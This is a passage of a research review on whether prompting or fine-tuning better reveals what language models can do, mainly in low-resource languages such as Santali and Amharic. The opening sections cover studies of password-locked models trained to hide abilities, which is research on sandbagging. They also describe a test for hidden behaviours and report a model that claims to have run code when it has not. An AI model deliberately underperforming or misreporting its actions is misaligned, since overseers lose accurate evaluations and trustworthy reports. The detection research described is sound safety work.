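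Across eleven password-locked models, steering recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Figures over 100% can arise because the tests had only 100 questions. On code, steering recovered 92% or more in three models specialised in programming but only 39% in a general one. Le and colleagues did not include few-shot prompting in the comparison.

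Both methods failed against Le's own version of circuit-breaking, where fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. This seems at odds with the 58% accuracy that Niyigaba and colleagues got by fine-tuning a circuit-broken Mistral, though the models and training differed. Le's team also found that the scoring method could inflate success. On one of the original circuit-broken models, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they checked only which answer letter the model rated most likely, but 35% when they let it write freely and required coherent text.

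### Larger models need fewer examples

Reasoning is a less artificial test case because nobody planted or suppressed anything. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made small gains or got worse at reasoning, even though their lower loss on held-out solutions showed that they had become better at predicting the text of such solutions.

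One possible explanation is that a larger model has more room to learn from the same 29 solutions. To test this, the researchers trained the 32B model with a rank-1 LoRA, which had 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and it still improved substantially. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* similarly reports that larger models need fewer trained parameters on the same data. It suggests that the knowledge may already be in the model and that training mainly changes the model's style, for instance by making its answers longer.

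This is good evidence that the large model already had much of what it needed, but weaker evidence about the small ones. These models have no password that unlocks their full ability for comparison, so the small ones may have lacked the ability, or had some of it and needed different demonstrations.

### What limited-parameter fine-tuning detects

If a model learns a behaviour unusually easily, it may have been disposed to it already. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. They then divide the resulting score by the score after training all of them. A ratio near 1 means the small update worked almost as well as the full one. Finally, they compare the ratio with those for other models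 or behaviours.

One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes writes as if it had run computer code when it hasn't, but only in response to certain prompts. Updating 5% of the parameters gave a ratio of 0.64 for that behaviour. The ratio was 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model. Updating between 3% and 25% of the parameters generally worked best. The difference disappeared when too few parameters were updated, because the models learned none of the behaviours, and also when all parameters were updated, because they learned every one.

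Kane and colleagues' test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, so running it on Amharic would not necessarily reveal how well a model knows the language. For one comparison behaviour, they trained Google's Gemma 3 to answer English questions in modern Greek. It needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn this about as well as it did with full training. Gemma's slowness to pick up the habit does not show that it knew little Greek. The researchers have also not established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

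### From a planted ability to a low-resource language

A password-locked model has the whole ability but was trained not to use it without the password. A model that does badly in Amharic, however, may have learned some of the vocabulary, little of the grammar, and nothing about how Amharic speakers write about sport, so there may be no prompt, password or steering direction that would make it do well.

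In a side experiment closer to the language problem, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a maths model to solve problems well in English but to imitate a weak model when the problem was in Spanish and used plain-text notation. A few good Spanish solutions restored correct answers in Spanish, even though the model had seen none during the locking. So when a model can read a language but fails to apply a skill it has in English, a few demonstrations may be enough. But Spanish is a high-resource language that this model could already read, so we can't infer from this experiment what would happen in Santali.

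A large gain from very few demonstrations is still good evidence of existing ability in any language, as long as the model has not just learned the answer format. A small gain is much harder to interpret, because few-shot prompting failed on Mistral-24B and fine-tuning failed on Le's circuit-broken models even though the ability was there in both cases. Needing many examples is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Recovering a fully intact ability on MMLU took hundreds of demonstrations, and, like MMLU, the topic test used in so many low-resource studies has very short answers. If a model needs 500 labelled Amharic sentences, that may be partly because one-word labels give it little to learn from.

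The ranking of the methods does not carry over to low-resource languages. It changed with how the ability was hidden, even between versions of the same model, and patchy knowledge of a language is unlike any of those forms of hiding. A further problem with steering is that it needs recordings of the model performing well. Le's team could get those with the password. In one experiment where they tried to do without it, recovery fell to about 28%.

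Good demonstrations are also hard to find. Where there are few skilled writers to hire or texts to use, researchers often turn to machine translation, and bad translations could limit a model just as Llama-7B's answers did. Reinforcement learning instead needs a way to check answers, which is easy in maths, and a model that sometimes gets one right. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) fine-tunes on worked solutions and then uses reinforcement learning. A model with earlier training on African-language text was a better starting point than one with instruction tuning alone. This suggests that models had to be taught some of the necessary Swahili before they could show their ability in maths, though the evidence is from one language and a test of 250 questions.

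Noise is also a bigger problem in low-resource languages, where gains are often much smaller than the gaps of 77 to 98 points in Le's eleven models. An error of a few points hardly mattered for those models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that after fine-tuning for reasoning, accuracy on a translated benchmark was close to uninformative. Random variation between training runs dominated it, the answer format distorted it, and test material leaked into the training data inflated it in ways that standard checks missed.

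## Which method scores higher on language-understanding tasks?

Fine-tuning usually scores higher than prompting on classifying text in a low-resource language if there are a few hundred labelled examples to train on. Prompting does about as well on some tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, and often does better when examples are scarce. But most of the studies behind these findings fine-tune one model and prompt another, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

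### From 30 training examples to 1,000

*Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU* (Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) compares the methods on five tasks. Two use English, Spanish, Turkish, Marathi and Amharic requests from bank and hotel customers. In *intent detection*, the model decides which of 62 intents a request expresses, such as asking about a savings account. In *value extraction*, it picks out details such as a sum of money or the number of adults, and an answer counts only if it matches exactly. The other three tasks are finding names in five African languages, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing which of two sentences is the more likely result of a third.

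The team fine-tuned four small models on 30, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Two of them, XLM-R and LaBSE, are *encoders*, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers that a small classifier uses to choose the answer. The other two, Flan-T5-Base and mT0-Base, write their answers as text. The team prompted GPT-3.5 and three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts had room for fewer than 30 examples.

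Razumovskaia's team report that the fine-tuned models matched or beat the prompted open models with 30 examples, and beat GPT-3.5 with 50 to 100. They later added Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger open model, for intent detection. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on that task. Each fine-tuned score is the best of the four small models' scores, which slightly favors fine-tuning.

| Language | GPT-3.5, prompted | Llama-3.1, prompted | Fine-tuned on 30 | Fine-tuned on 100 | Fine-tuned on 1,000 |
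|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 19.2 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 44.1 | 71.2 |
| Marathi | 48.3 | 57.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 78.9 |
| Turkish | 46.1 | 59.5 | 32.2 | 51.6 | 81.6 |
| Spanish | 58.3 | 61.7 | 49.7 | 62.4 | 83.9 |
| English | 64.2 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

With 30 training examples, LaBSE beat Llama-3.1 in Amharic by 29.98 to 26.57, but that gap is too small to mean much on a test of 300 requests. In Marathi, Llama-3.1 won by 57.03 to 30.80. It was still ahead in Marathi and Turkish when the small models had 100 examples, and fell behind only at 500. The threshold of 50 to 100 examples therefore applies to GPT-3.5, and a stronger prompted model can raise it a good deal. Even for GPT-3.5 the threshold is a little uncertain, because the paper also reports higher GPT-3.5 scores in Spanish and Turkish, 63 and 59, on what appears to be the same test. If those scores are right, GPT-3.5 was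 still ahead of the small models at 100 examples in both languages.

The detailed results include some clear exceptions to the researchers' claim that their findings hold across all tasks and setups. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the prompted Flan-T5-XL scored 78% in Spanish and 63% in Russian. No fine-tuned model scored above 66% in Spanish or 56% in Russian, even with 1,000 examples. Flan-T5-XL had an advantage because its developers had already trained it on the English dataset from which this test derives. Although it was prompted in this experiment, it had effectively been fine-tuned for the task in English.

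Another exception came when the team trained models on one domain, such as banking, and tested them on the other, hotels. With 100 training examples, the best fine-tuned model scored 32 in Turkish, compared with 43 for GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned model had scored 52 when the training and test requests came from the same domain. Much of what the small models learned from 100 examples was evidently about banking or hotels rather than about Turkish.

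Fine-tuning had its largest advantage in value extraction. With 100 training examples, XLM-R scored 40 in Amharic and 36 in Marathi, while GPT-3.5 scored 11 and 16. The answer format probably explains some of that gap. A prompted model has to copy out each value, name its type and put the right symbols in between, while XLM-R only labels words already in the sentence, so it cannot get the format wrong. The prompted mT0-XL scored zero, and its answers neither followed the format nor contained the right values. Llama-3.1 also mostly failed to follow the format, so the team left it out of this comparison.

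*BUFFET* (Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, gave the two methods matched sets of a few examples in each target language. But its best fine-tuned model, the 580-million-parameter mT5-base, had usually trained on a large English dataset too. That model averaged 61 on classification and question answering, while prompted ChatGPT averaged 65. When mT5-base trained only on the target-language examples, it averaged 41.

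### What the two methods cost

A prompted model needs fewer labelled examples than a fine-tuned one, but it takes more time and memory for each request. Razumovskaia and colleagues measured these requirements for intent detection. LaBSE answered a request in about 4 milliseconds and the fine-tuned mT0-Base in 81 milliseconds, while GPT-3.5 took 2.8 seconds and Llama-3.1 almost 14 seconds. Llama-3.1 also needed 18 gigabytes of memory to run, while the small models needed at most 6, even during training.

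The largest expense was paying people to write the labels. Thirty examples cost about £16 in a high-resource language and £19 in a low-resource one. Using 100 training examples added £37.50 on average and raised scores by about 15 points over prompted GPT-3.5. At the time, 300 requests to GPT-3.5 cost £3 to £4, so £37.50 would have paid for roughly 3,000. At those prices, and leaving aside the cost of running the small model, a bank with thousands of customers would soon recover the cost of labelling, but someone with a few hundred documents to sort would not.

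A fine-tuned model also does only the task it was trained for. A team that needs ten tasks in ten languages might have to collect a hundred training sets, whereas a single prompted model could attempt every task in all ten languages.

### African languages, task by task

*AfroBench* covers much more, with 22 datasets in 64 African languages. For most understanding tasks, Ojo and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R adapted to African languages. They compared it with prompted models that saw no worked examples, using the best of several prompts for each task. Fine-tuning had an overall advantage of about 11.5 points, but this varied greatly by task. The scores below are accuracy or F1, depending on the task.

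| Task | Fine-tuned | GPT-4o, prompted | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 84.6 | 40.7 | 41.8 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 89.4 | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| Detecting intent | 93.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Detecting hate speech | 77.2 | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| Answering questions across languages | 52.5 | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| Judging sentiment | 72.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Sorting by topic | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
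| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 61.4 | 64.3 | 62.0 |

Fine-tuning scores much higher than prompting on tasks that require labeling individual words, and slightly lower on classifying topics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. *ltzGLUE* (2026), a set of tests in Luxembourgish, found nearly the same pattern, with fine-tuned encoders doing better on tasks with complex structure and prompted models competitive mainly on those two tasks. Prompted answers in Luxembourgish also varied a lot between runs and prompt wordings.

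A model can often identify a topic from a few words, and it has probably seen categories like "sports" and "health" many times. Part-of-speech labelling is harder because the model has to choose among 17 tags for every word and follow the annotators' conventions. For name-finding, the prompted models also had to follow a set format, writing out the names with a special symbol between them. The gap of more than 40 points on that task is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o cannot recognise a name in Hausa.

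Labelling conventions affect scores even when the output is a single word, as in hate speech detection. The dataset distinguishes hate, which targets a group, from ordinary abuse. Ojo's team explained this distinction in the prompt, but they note that it often confuses native speakers too. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 64 to 69, still below the fine-tuned model's 77. For one Yoruba tweet that called Igbo people brainless, Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its answer from abuse to hate when given the examples, though it may have understood the tweet equally well both times.

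Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not close the larger gaps between prompting and fine-tuning. GPT-4o's score rose from 41 to 45 on finding names but fell from 74 to 72 on identifying intents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 61 to 33 on tagging parts of speech. These are poor results for few-shot prompting, but AfroXLMR was fine-tuned on each task's whole training set, so they do not show how the two methods would compare if both had only five examples.

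The fine-tuned average also leaves out the tasks where fine-tuning would be hardest. Ojo and colleagues tested only prompting on reading comprehension, science questions, exam questions and maths.

Sentiment results differ between studies. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that models prompted without examples often matched or beat fine-tuned ones on sentiment in parliamentary speeches, and on topic and genre. The prompted models did about as well in South Slavic languages as in English, so the language may not have hurt their performance much. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish encoder, beat prompted models at classifying Turkish texts into three sentiment classes. The number and subtlety of the labels may matter too. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (November 2026)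 cites earlier work in which prompted models came close to fine-tuned ones on simple sentiment but fell behind on finer emotional categories. It describes the choice between the methods as still debated.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps, but published *AfroBench* results do not show whether the ranking of the two methods has changed. Ojo's team later tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a smaller version of the benchmark with 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 scored 84% on intents, up from GPT-4o's 78% but still below AfroXLMR's 94%, which covers a slightly larger set of languages. The smaller version leaves out name-finding, parts of speech and hate speech, so it cannot show whether prompted models have caught up on the tasks where they were furthest behind. The project page of McGill NLP, the Montreal research group that hosts the benchmark, lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as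 the leaders. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) highlights GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 for their results on the smaller version. Neither source highlights a model released in 2026.

### Finding Wikipedia claims that need a citation

*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that uses newer prompted models. It tests whether models can tell if a sentence from Wikipedia needs a citation. It takes sentences from high-quality articles in 18 languages and uses the articles' own citations as the answers. Half the test sentences needed a citation, so guessing would score 50%.

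The team prompted GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fine-tuned several smaller models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The Llama results below come from a version that uses a classifier instead of generating a written answer. The low-resource column averages Norwegian, Azerbaijani, Macedonian, Armenian and Albanian. Norwegian is a surprising inclusion, but the team followed the grading by Joshi and colleagues, which also places Uzbek in the middle resource group.

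| Method | English | Uzbek | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model, with examples | 82.0% | 67.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama, 5,000 examples in the tested language | 89.7% | 57.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama, English examples only | 89.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama, English plus 500 in the tested language | – | 72.5% | 64.4% |

In Uzbek, the Llama model fine-tuned only on English examples scored 64.73%, and Gemini with a few-shot prompt scored 67.20%. After training on 500 Uzbek examples, the Llama model scored 72.46%. The test had only 500 sentences, so each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. Gemini's lead over the English-only model could easily be chance. The Uzbek-trained model's lead over Gemini is more convincing but still not large. The English-only model beat the best prompted model in eight of the ten middle- and low-resource languages, all except Uzbek and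 Armenian.

The Uzbek results also depend heavily on the fine-tuning recipe, and testing only one could have led to the opposite conclusion about which method is better. Llama did worse after training on 5,000 Uzbek sentences than after training on English alone. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on English to write its answer as text, it scored 71% in Uzbek, above Gemini, before seeing any Uzbek examples. One version of XLM-R never got past 50%.

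Fine-tuning's advantage here may have little to do with language. The fine-tuned Llama beat the best prompted model by about 8 points in English and 7 points in the low-resource group. If fine-tuning had mainly made up for weak knowledge of Albanian or Armenian, its advantage should have been much smaller in English. More likely, training taught the model Wikipedia editors' citation habits, which a prompt can describe only roughly.

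Another experiment supports this. The team machine-translated the English test sentences into the other languages and gave them to the models trained only on English. Llama scored up to 87%, close to its score in English. On sentences from those languages' own Wikipedias, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points. Changing the language lowered the model's accuracy only a little, though machine-translated text may be unusually easy to read. The different subjects and citation habits of each Wikipedia seem to have lowered it much more.

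### Fine-tuning one model and prompting another

Quaremba and colleagues fine-tuned Llama but did not report how it did when prompted, and they prompted GPT-5.2 and Gemini without fine-tuning them. The main comparisons by Ojo's and Razumovskaia's teams have the same gap. If A is the fine-tuned model and B the prompted one, the difference between their scores has two parts:

A fine-tuned − B prompted = (A fine-tuned − B fine-tuned) + (B fine-tuned − B prompted)

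The total difference in scores combines the difference between the models with the effect fine-tuning would have on B. A study that never fine-tunes B can measure only the total.

In Amharic, fine-tuned LaBSE beat prompted Llama-3.1 by 3.4 points (30 to 26.6), but either model could be better when both are fine-tuned on the same 30 examples. If Llama-3.1 would have scored 50 after fine-tuning, it would be the better model by 20 points, and fine-tuning would have improved its score by 23.4. If it would have scored only 20, LaBSE would be the better model by 10 points, and fine-tuning would have lowered Llama-3.1's score by 6.6.

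In Amharic, scores vary widely between models even when the method is the same. After fine-tuning on the same 100 requests, LaBSE scored 44, XLM-R 29, mT0-Base 26 and Flan-T5-Base 14. Among the prompted models, Llama-3.1 scored 27 and Flan-T5-XL scored 3. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing which models to compare.

Razumovskaia and colleagues explain that they tested the two methods on different models because an encoder cannot write an answer to a prompt and they lacked the resources to fine-tune the larger models. This is a reasonable choice for a study about which system to use in practice, but the main comparison cannot show which method brings out more of a model's latent ability.

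Flan-T5-Base and mT0-Base both reached about 83 in Spanish after training on 1,000 requests, so they learned the task about equally well. On the same requests in Amharic, mT0-Base reached 70 and Flan-T5-Base only 20. The developers of mT0 had pretrained it on many languages, while Flan-T5's training was mostly in English and a few other high-resource languages. A thousand labelled sentences were evidently not enough to make up for this difference. mT0-Base probably scored well because it had already learned some Amharic, although it is also the larger model.

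LaBSE provides stronger evidence, because the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the classifier on top. Trained on 1,000 English requests and none in Amharic, the classifier still scored 64 in Amharic. Training on 1,000 Amharic requests raised this only to 71. The English examples could train the classifier to recognize the intents but not to process Amharic, so that ability must already have been in LaBSE. Fine-tuning in another language was enough to reveal it.

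GPT-3.5 scored 64 on intents in English, which shows that it could do the task. In Amharic it scored 19 with Amharic examples in the prompt and 15 with English ones. Its score rose to 32 when a separate system first translated the Amharic requests into English, so at least part of its low score came from difficulty reading Amharic rather than from misunderstanding the task.

Comparing the methods directly requires prompting and fine-tuning the same model, or at least models of similar size. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reviews earlier studies that used models of similar size and reports that fine-tuning often did significantly better. Those studies all used English or other high-resource languages, which the models had already learned.

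## Does the answer change when the model barely knows the language or its script?

Yes. Fine-tuning usually works better than prompting for sorting texts by topic when the model has some grasp of the language, but it can fail almost completely when the model knows neither the language nor its script. In that case, a prompt that includes some English translation works better. Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested both methods on the same three models, so differences between models do not distort the comparison.

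The researchers chose 20 languages that the models represent poorly. Five have scripts that are rare in training data: Nko, Santali, Tamasheq, Tigrinya and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Seven others use the Latin script, four use Arabic and four use Cyrillic. The models were DeepSeek (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion).

### Six prompts and one kind of fine-tuning

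All the prompts had English instructions. They differed in what else they contained, and so in what someone would have to prepare.

| Method | What the model gets | What someone has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | The instruction and the test sentence | Nothing |
| Translated sentence | Also another sentence in the language, with its English translation but no topic | Translated sentences |
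| Glossary | Also an English meaning for every word in the test sentence | A dictionary |
| English words only | The English meanings in their original order, without the test sentence | A dictionary |
| Few-shot prompt | Also another sentence in the language, with its topic | Labelled sentences |
| Few-shot prompt with translation | Also another sentence, with its topic and English translation | Labelled and translated sentences |
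| IA3 fine-tuning | Training on labelled sentences, then the plain prompt | 701 labelled sentences |

Some versions had up to five extra sentences, but the few-shot scores below appear to come from prompts with only one.

The search formula that picked a similar translated sentence had all 701 training sentences to choose from. With a randomly chosen sentence, Llama scored 18% in Santali, barely above its 15% with no help. Getting the full benefit would therefore require a fair-sized collection of translated sentences, so using a translated sentence instead of 701 labels saves less than it seems to.

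### Two measures that predict whether fine-tuning will work

Li's team explained the fine-tuning results with two measures that anyone can calculate before training. *Information parity* compares how well a model predicts a text with how well it predicts the English translation:

information parity = −log p(English translation) / −log p(text in the other language)

Each half of the fraction is a number of bits, as in excess description length. A value of 1 means that the model finds the two texts equally predictable. DeepSeek's value for Santali is 0.17, so it needs about six times as many bits for the Santali text as for the English. Its value for Urdu is 0.36. (The paper's definition has the fraction the other way up, but its figures only make sense with English on top.)

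Information parity can also rise because a model has become worse at English. This makes comparisons between models less reliable, but it doesn't affect comparisons between languages within one model. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which studies how to adapt models to single languages, avoids the problem by taking the English figure from a fixed reference model.

The other measure concerns the *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. A common English word is often a single token. When a tokeniser has no entry for a character, it may fall back on the bytes that computers use to store that character. The *token-to-byte ratio* shows how often this happens:

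token-to-byte ratio = number of tokens / number of bytes

If every byte becomes its own token, the ratio is 1. DeepSeek's ratio for Santali is 0.99.

### Why raw bytes make it hard to learn from little data

The Santali script is called Ol Chiki. Computers usually store text in a format called UTF-8, which uses three bytes for each Ol Chiki letter. The word "chiki" has four letters in this script, so a model that reads raw bytes gets 12 tokens:

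| Letter | Sound | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ᱪ | ch | E1 B1 AA |
| ᱤ | i | E1 B1 A4 |
| ᱠ | k | E1 B1 A0 |
| ᱤ | i | E1 B1 A4 |

Every letter in the script starts with the bytes E1 B1, so two thirds of the tokens identify only the script. The third byte identifies the letter, but a letter such as "i" appears in sentences on every topic. In English, a single token for "football" is strong evidence that a sentence is about sport. In Santali, the model first has to learn which long strings of bytes form words, then which words go with which topics, from only 701 labelled sentences.

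The model can reduce its training loss more easily by picking up accidental patterns in those sentences. This is *overfitting*, in which predictions keep improving on the training sentences but not on new ones. Li's team found that overfitting began very early for the languages that gained little. After fine-tuning, Llama scored 27% in Santali and DeepSeek 24%, about what a program would get by always naming the most common topic.

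Raw bytes also make the text longer. Llama needs about 12 times as many tokens for a Santali sentence as for its English translation, and so about 12 times as much computation to read it. Bengali letters also take three bytes each, and *BanglaBox* (2026), a Bengali speech system, rejected raw bytes partly because ordinary sentences would no longer fit within its limit of 256 tokens.

Gemma's results are some evidence that the tokeniser itself matters. Gemma needs only about 5 times as many tokens for Santali as for English, and fine-tuning raised its score from 33% to 61%. Its information parity for Santali was almost the same as Llama's (0.28 and 0.27). But Gemma also scored 19 points higher than Llama before fine-tuning, so it may already have known more Santali.

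Comparisons within one model avoid that problem. Llama has nearly the same information parity for Dzongkha (0.25) and Tigrinya (0.26), but its tokeniser handles Dzongkha better. After fine-tuning, Llama scored 63% in Dzongkha and only 39% in Tigrinya. DeepSeek processes both Tigrinya and Santali almost entirely as raw bytes, yet fine-tuning raised its Tigrinya score from 19% to 46%. Li and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's better knowledge of Tigrinya, but its information parity was 0.20 for Tigrinya and 0.17 for Santali, a small difference to explain such a large gap. With only five rare-script languages, it is also hard to rule out other causes.

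When the script is familiar, fine-tuning can work even if the model seems to know very little of the language. The test presents Minangkabau, an Indonesian language, in Arabic script. Llama's information parity for Minangkabau was 0.23, lower than for Santali, but fine-tuning still raised Llama's score from 25% to 58%. Minangkabau's close relation to Malay may have helped, but the score for Nuer, a South Sudanese language in Latin script, also rose, from 26% to 46%.

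*Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) tested the effect of script more directly by rewriting languages in characters that the model had already seen. This helped in languages with unseen scripts. Even an arbitrary cipher, which gave no clue to pronunciation or meaning, produced notable gains. The study's tokeniser replaced unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" marker, which destroys information. The models that Li's team used represent these characters as raw bytes, which preserve the information in an awkward form, so rewriting might help them less.

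Punjabi allows a similar comparison because people write it in several scripts. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Worked examples made one model's performance collapse in the Gurmukhi script and drop 8.5% in Shahmukhi, a script based on Arabic, but did not hurt it in Latin letters. The strongest models transferred what they learned from examples between scripts almost perfectly, so this weakness may be disappearing from leading models.

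Adding tokens for a missing script to the tokeniser helps only if the model is then trained on text that contains them. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) added 30,000 tokens to XLM-R for the script used by Amharic and Tigrinya. The added tokens alone made the model worse at recognising names in Tigrinya when they contained words outside its original vocabulary, but with further training on ordinary text in that script, it beat the original XLM-R. Adelani's team had earlier tried the same approach for Nko and gained 17 points on the topic test, but still scored lower than Li's team did by putting translations in a prompt.

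### Three groups of languages

Li and colleagues sorted the languages into three groups by their results on Llama. The table gives example results from each group as percentages. The "translation aid" column shows the better result from using either the translated sentence or the glossary. It leaves out the Santali and Minangkabau glossaries, which may have leaked the reference translation.

| Language | Script | Plain prompt | Translation aid | Few-shot prompt | IA3 fine-tuning |
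|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language and script nearly unknown** | | | | | |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 14.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 27.0 |
| Tamasheq | Tifinagh | 16.2 | 47.5 | 33.8 | 29.0 |
| Tigrinya | Ge'ez | 16.7 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| **Better known, plain score below 45%** | | | | | |
| Dzongkha | Tibetan | 12.7 | 48.0 | 23.5 | 62.7 |
| Minangkabau | Arabic | 24.5 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 57.8 |
| Luo | Latin | 36.3 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
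| Central Kurdish | Arabic | 44.6 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| **Plain score above 45%** | | | | | |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 59.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 82.4 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 61.8 | 63.7 | 66.2 | 85.8 |

When Llama had very little proficiency in either the language or the script, translation aids generally did best, followed by few-shot prompting and then fine-tuning. The exception was Tigrinya, where fine-tuning tied with the translation aid. With 204 test sentences, each score has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

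Fine-tuning was the best method for nearly all the other languages. Where the plain score was below 45%, neither a translation aid nor a few-shot prompt was consistently better than the other, and the aid scored higher in five of nine languages. Where it was above 45%, few-shot prompting came second to fine-tuning in all seven languages.

Excluding the languages the models barely knew, fine-tuning beat the best prompting method by an average of 13 points on DeepSeek and Llama and 8 on Gemma. One exception was Dzongkha, where DeepSeek scored 50% after fine-tuning but 68% when given only the English words.

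The grouping is also partly circular. Li's team defined the "nearly unknown" languages as those with fine-tuned scores below 40%, so fine-tuning was bound to look bad in that group. Dzongkha has a rare script and Llama's lowest plain score of all 20 languages, but it falls outside the group because fine-tuning worked. A low plain score in a new language therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning will fail. The token-to-byte ratio and information parity are better warnings, but a small trial run would be better still.

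Fine-tuning also helped in English, raising Llama's score from 77% to 93% and Gemma's from 65% to 93%. The models could already read English, so they were probably learning how the annotators chose between topics. Gemma gained nearly as much in Kazakh (26 points) and Urdu (24) as in English (28), so its gains in those two languages could also come almost entirely from learning the task rather than the language. A model that can't read Santali can't apply what it learns about the annotators' choices, which would explain why fine-tuning did so little for Llama there.

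### What a translation aid reveals

The largest gain from a single translated sentence was 36 points, for Llama in Santali. Across the three models, languages that scored below 30% without this aid gained more than 22 points on average, while those above 30% gained less than 7. Llama's score in Kazakh fell by 10 points. The published table lists the same scores for Gemma and Llama with this aid in all 20 languages, which must be a copying error, so only the DeepSeek and Llama results can be checked.

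Both DeepSeek and Llama did worse in all five rare-script languages when the prompt included a topic label with the translated sentence. Llama's score in Santali fell from 51% to 37%. Li and colleagues suggest that a label may be useless to a model that knows too little of the language. The two prompts were also worded differently, so the label may not fully explain the drop.

Adding more translated sentences did not reliably help either, especially in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces. Five extra Santali sentences make the prompt very long, and the models may have had trouble using it.

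A further experiment shows how little Santali the models needed to know to benefit from a glossary. Li's team randomly paired the words of each test sentence with words from its English translation. Most of the pairings were wrong, so the models could not have used them to work out what any particular Santali word meant. Scores were still nearly the same as with a proper glossary, but they dropped sharply when the English words came from a different sentence.

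The models were evidently choosing a topic from the English words. Testing a model with a glossary therefore shows that it can sort texts by topic, which its English scores had already shown. A translated sentence reveals less of the answer, but a model could still connect it with the test sentence by matching repeated strings of characters, without understanding any Santali.

Glossaries made by the translation system NLLB helped Llama in every language that NLLB handled well, but lowered Llama's scores in some languages that NLLB handled poorly. In Jingpho, a language of Myanmar, the score fell from 31% to 21%. Automatic glossaries are therefore less useful for the languages that need them most, because making a good one requires a system that already translates the language well.

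Reading comprehension is a harder test of translation aids because one or two familiar words are rarely enough to answer a question. Li and colleagues repeated part of the study on Belebele with Llama, using 600 training questions and 207 test questions in each of 11 languages. Word glossaries did not help. Translated passages often helped, but less than they did on the topic test. Fine-tuning did best in nine of the 11 languages and raised the Basque score from 42% to 62%.

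Tigrinya was the only rare-script language in that comparison. Llama scored 28% with a plain prompt, 27% after fine-tuning and 30% with translated passages. Guessing would score 25%, and the sampling error is about 3 points, so these results can't show which method is better. They suggest that neither training nor translation gave the model much ability to read Tigrinya.

### Other kinds of training and larger models

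A fine-tuning method other than IA3 might have done better. Quaremba and colleagues found that small amounts of data in a new language helped their larger models consistently only when the learning rate was much lower than usual. Li's team did try lower learning rates in the languages where IA3 had failed, going down to one eightieth of the usual rate.

Results from XLM-R also suggest that IA3 was not the only problem. Adelani's team fine-tuned all of XLM-R's weights, but it still scored only 23% to 27% in Nko, Santali, Tamasheq and Dzongkha. It scored 68% in Tigrinya, probably because the model's training text included Amharic, a related language with the same script.

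Another option is to train a model to make better use of the help in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) did this for translating unfamiliar languages, with linguistic notes in the prompt. Reinforcement learning carried over to new languages better than ordinary fine-tuning, which overfitted to the languages in the training set. This could suit a language like Santali, because the model would learn the skill from languages with more data.

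A more serious limit is that the models have only seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. No one appears to have repeated the full comparison on larger models. The closest test is in *Rashid*, where Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) created languages that GPT-5.1 could not have seen. They consistently swapped the letters in languages such as German, Hindi and Turkish, which preserves the grammar but makes every word unfamiliar. They checked that language models could not undo the cipher, even with step-by-step instructions.

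The team then gave GPT-5.1 exam questions and two other understanding tasks in these languages. Word meanings and three worked examples improved its scores, but adding grammar notes did not. It did best when it first used all this material to translate the question into English and then answered the English version. This method added no information about the language, so answering directly had understated what the model could do with the material in the prompt. Even so, GPT-5.1 scored far lower than it did in the original languages.

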